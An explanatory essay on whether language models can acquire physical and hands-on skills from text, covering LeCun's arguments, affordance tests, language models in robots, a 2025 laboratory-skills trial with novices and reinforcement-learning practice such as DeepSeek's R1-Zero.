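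Later models handled the example easily. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting rapid progress in AI, says that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease," though he doesn't reproduce its answer. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) prints some answers to similar questions. When told that a vase stood in the middle of a table one meter across, ChatGPT replied that the vase would fall if someone pushed it 51 centimeters in any direction. This is right, since the edge is 50 centimeters away. It added that a glass vase would probably shatter on a paved floor, while a metal one might only dent. Current chatbots answer LeCun's own question correctly, and often mention that a sudden push could make the object slide or topple.

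LeCun was therefore wrong about this example, but he also made a more general argument about quantity. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That is about 50 times as much as a language model's training text, which he put at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes and which would take a person 170,000 years to read. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he assumed that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, which does add up to about 10¹⁵ bytes over the roughly 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake.

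The estimate of the optic nerve's data rate may be too high. Xie and Alanwar report a figure of about 10 million bits per second for a human retina, which researchers scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. For two eyes, that is 2.5 megabytes per second, so the child would have seen about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, only seven times as much as the text.

Whichever figure is right, bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn. By the lower estimate, a child who stares at a wall for an hour still takes in nine gigabytes. Blind children also learn that a cup moves with the table, although an estimate from the 1980s puts the data rate of touch at only a tenth that of vision. Learning a skill from text depends more on whether the text contains the particular information the skill requires than on its size. Text contains the law of friction, but hardly anything about how a wet glass feels just before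 it slips.

LeCun's recent statements put more weight on acting. He told an audience at Brown University (2026) that AI needs *world models*, which take the current state of the world and an imagined action and predict what state will follow. In symbols,

next state = f(current state, action).

In the 2022 interview, he explained how engineers have used such models since the 1960s to control rockets:

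1. Measure the current state.
2. Imagine several sequences of actions and use the model to predict where each one leads.
3. Choose the best sequence and carry out only its first step.
4. Measure again and repeat.

This procedure turns predictions into control if they are accurate enough and arrive in time. A rough model is enough for some decisions. In LeCun's example, a learner driving beside a cliff needs to know only that turning the wheel toward the edge would take the car over it. A text-only model can predict that too. Balancing a bicycle, however, requires numerical predictions several times a second from a system that can sense the tilt.

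### Fanning a fire with a map

*Affordances* are the psychologist James Gibson's term for the uses an object offers. A chair, for example, affords sitting. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that language models can learn affordances, mostly because people write about them. Asking about uses that people rarely mention is therefore a better test.

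In 2000, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson studied how people understand sentences about unusual uses of objects. In one of their examples, described in *Embodied Language Grounding with 3D Visual Feature Representations* (2019), people easily accept that a man could protect his face from the wind with a newspaper, but not with a matchbox. Few readers have probably seen either sentence before. According to Glenberg's theory, which *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling* (2018) summarizes, readers connect the words to objects or mental images of them, work out what those objects could be used for, and then use the sentence's grammar to fit these uses together.

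Latent semantic analysis, the method that had drawn rough maps of American cities from newspapers, could not tell sensible uses of objects from silly ones. More than twenty years later, Glenberg and Cameron Jones repeated the test with three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. One item tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to Alice fanning the flames with a map than with a rock. All three models did poorly, according to the workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022). In a 2022 paper, Jones and other colleagues found that GPT-3 did assign higher probabilities to workable uses, but that these probabilities accounted for only about a third of workability's effect on people's judgments.

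GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its successors soon did much better on written physics. West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of students' understanding of Newtonian mechanics. Its answers came close to an expert's, with a few notable exceptions, whereas the version of ChatGPT from a few months earlier had shown only minimal understanding. But *NEWTON* (2023), which asked models about the physical attributes of everyday objects, found that a model's performance varied from one attribute to another.

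*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with Google's Gemma-3-27B on very short stories about a man called Ali. Each story has a gap and two words that could fill it. These are some of its examples:

| Story | People who chose the right word | Gemma's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ali knocks over a full glass. Is the table wet or dry? | 95% | Right |
| A sheet of paper is still in one piece after Ali has done something to it. Did he fold it or rip it? | 96% | Right |
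| Ali puts his hand on the stove and isn't burnt. Was it on or off? | 86% | Right |
| Ali moves an ice cube to the counter. The choice is between "table" and "stove." | 95% | Wrong |
| Soup is on the table. The choice is between "colder" and "warmer." | 31% | Wrong |

These items were chosen to illustrate where people and the model agree and where they don't, so they don't show how often Gemma goes wrong. Gemma also learned from images, so its successes can't be credited to text alone. Still, the story about the piece of paper is a good test of more than word association, because folding and ripping both go naturally with paper and only what happens to it afterwards rules one of them out.

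All of these tests ask for statements or predictions, whereas *I-PHYRE* (2023) asked GPT-4 to act in a simulated world of balls and blocks, where timing mattered. GPT-4 had to plan from only a description of the starting position. It solved some of the simpler puzzles but failed others, and its average score was 75 on the basic puzzles and −29 on those that combined several elements. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may understand physical concepts and still be poor at using them interactively. But a person who had to decide when to act without watching the balls would probably do badly too.

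### What words contribute to a robot

In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun asks why language models can pass the bar exam when no robot can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn in one go. Robots have improved since he asked this in 2024, and many newer ones contain a language model. The language model's contribution is easier to see in robots where it is a separate part.

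Google researchers built one called SayCan in 2022, using PaLM, a text-only model. When someone told the robot that they had spilled a drink, PaLM estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step. PaLM could not see the room, so a second system, trained on the robot's own experience, estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product:

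score = P(the skill is useful) × P(the skill will succeed here).

Suppose PaLM rates "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is within reach, the actions' chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each rating by its chance of success gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. In a test kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable plan for 84 percent of 101 instructions and carried it out for 74 percent. PaLM alone chose a suitable plan for only 67 percent.

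PaLM supplied the information that a spill calls for a sponge but contributed nothing to grasping one. The robot's movements came largely from 68,000 demonstrations that people recorded over 11 months by remotely controlling ten robots.

A language model can also help a robot practice. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write *reward functions*, short programs that score how well a simulated robot is doing. GPT-4 read a description of the task and the simulator's code, then wrote several reward functions. A separate program trained a robot by trial and error with each one and reported the results. GPT-4 then revised the best reward function. After a few rounds, the robots beat those trained with experts' reward functions on 83 percent of 29 tasks. One simulated hand learned to spin a pen between its fingers.

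GPT-4 had to define what counts as progress, such as the pen turning without falling, which people can put into words. It could do this without being able to spin the pen itself, much as someone who has never played a sport can coach it. The skill came from an enormous number of attempts in a simulator, which runs much faster than real time and where failed attempts cause no damage.

*Vision-language-action models* combine these parts in a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations. Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a model of this kind, in April 2025. The model first generates a small task in words, such as picking up a plate, and then computes about a second of joint movements at a time. Its training data included roughly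 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. After training, it could control robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

Success rates depend heavily on the test. In 2025 Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang raised the success rate of an existing model, OpenVLA, from 76.5 to 97.1 percent on a common set of simulated tasks. They kept the same language model inside it but changed how the network produced movements and learned them from demonstrations.

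A robot can also succeed without using the words. Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained robots in scenes where the arrangement of the objects always revealed the task, then tested them with an instruction for a different task. One robot followed the new instruction in 0 percent of trials, although the same design succeeded in 97 percent when only the instruction identified the task. Another, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28 percent of trials and completed neither task in 42 percent. Robots evidently learn to rely on whatever cue is enough to succeed in training, so a high success rate alone does not show that a robot understands its instructions.

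Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, allows a fairly direct test of whether learning from the web makes a robot better at moving. A network of five billion parameters trained only on robot demonstrations succeeded about 9 percent of the time on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. When the network had first learned from images and text on the web, it succeeded 42 percent of the time. The robot had learned to apply the movements in the demonstrations to more things, for example by moving an object to a picture of a celebrity who appeared in none of them. However, the researchers noted that it had not acquired any new movements this way.

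RT-2's early training included images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. A 2022 experiment by Machel Reid and colleagues does. They took a network that had learned to predict text and trained it on recorded movements to control simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper. It did better than a network that started from random settings. But in 2023 Zecheng Wang and colleagues got just as much improvement by first training the network on meaningless sequences of random symbols. At least in these simulations, the benefit seems to have come from starting with better-adjusted settings, not from any information about movement in the text.

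### Novices in a laboratory

Unlike a robot, a person who reads instructions already has a practiced body, so someone who has poured water and threaded needles can learn a great deal from a sentence about a new task. Words can also direct a learner's attention. In 1998 Gabriele Wulf and colleagues had people practice on a ski simulator and found that they learned better when told to think about the wheels under the platform than about their feet. Many later studies had similar results, although a 2024 review concluded that much of the apparent benefit came from journals' preference for positive results.

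Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models can help people acquire hands-on laboratory skills. This also matters for security, because the same skills could help someone make a dangerous virus. In an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Neither group received any training beyond safety and a short course on using language models. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

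The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19 percent to finish with the internet alone and 40 percent with models. At the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36 percent of the time. Other results lean toward a modest benefit:

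- People with models did better on one of the core tasks, growing cells: 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others. This fell just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant.
- At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models got that far.
- When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

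Models score very well on written tests of the same kind of know-how. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images, chosen because their answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists answered an average of 22 percent correctly on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent correctly. The novices in the trial had access to o3, so some of them were consulting a model that outscored most experts on this test.

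Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because experts write the questions in such tests. An expert knows which details to mention and can tell when an answer is wrong, while a novice may not know what to ask. People in the trial who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and those with access to models found them less helpful over the weeks. The laser builders had the same problem when neither the writer nor the reader could tell what was missing.

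Some of the failures, though, came from errors in written knowledge rather than poor physical skill. One core task required people to analyze genetic sequences and choose materials, and the models often gave them the wrong ones. Better models should make fewer of these errors. More than half of the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells, even though this was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor because it depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

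The trial did not test words alone either, because both groups could watch videos, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. They also had 39 four-hour sessions in which to practice and retry what had failed. The results suggest that people can learn some laboratory skills from a combination of text, video and practice, without an in-person teacher. To find out how much the words contributed, researchers would have to give one group written instructions and another group videos, with the same time to practice. It would also be worthwhile to repeat the original trial with current models, since those in the study were more than a year old by late 2026.

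### Practice without a body

The best robots, too, now improve on their demonstrations through practice. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described a version of its model that learns from its own attempts and people's corrections as well as from demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, practice roughly halved the failure rate. But each attempt required a physical robot, took time and often used up coffee.

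A text-only model can practice far more cheaply if the task is itself made of text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had first learned to predict text and then practiced on problems whose answers a program could check. Nobody gave it worked solutions to copy during the practice. The method works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
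2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets a score that compares it with the rest of the group: score = (R − average) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the text of solutions with positive scores more probable, and that of solutions with negative scores less probable.

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. R1-Zero's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent. During training, it also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps without being told to.

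The model gained this skill from the results of its own attempts, so the skill didn't have to appear in anything people had written. But practice may have made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so it can improve only on problems it already solves occasionally. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models before and after such training. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original versions solved as many problems or more. On this evidence, practice mostly brought out abilities the models had already acquired from text, much as a probe can find an answer that a model almost never gives.

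Practice can, however, create a skill from scratch. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. It then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero was not a language model, but it shows that Yue's result reflects how those models were trained rather than a general limit on practice. Go made this easier because every game has a winner, so even a program playing itself at random gets some wins to learn from.

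Mathematics and computer code suit a text-only model for a related reason. A program is text, so the model can produce the program itself, and a computer can run it and return the results. The model can take its time and easily try again after a failure. A cyclist also learns from the results of her actions, but a description of her ride can't replace the bicycle. To practice riding, a model would need at least a simulator that responds to its steering. To ride on a real street, it would need sensors and motors, and it would have to respond within a fraction of a second.
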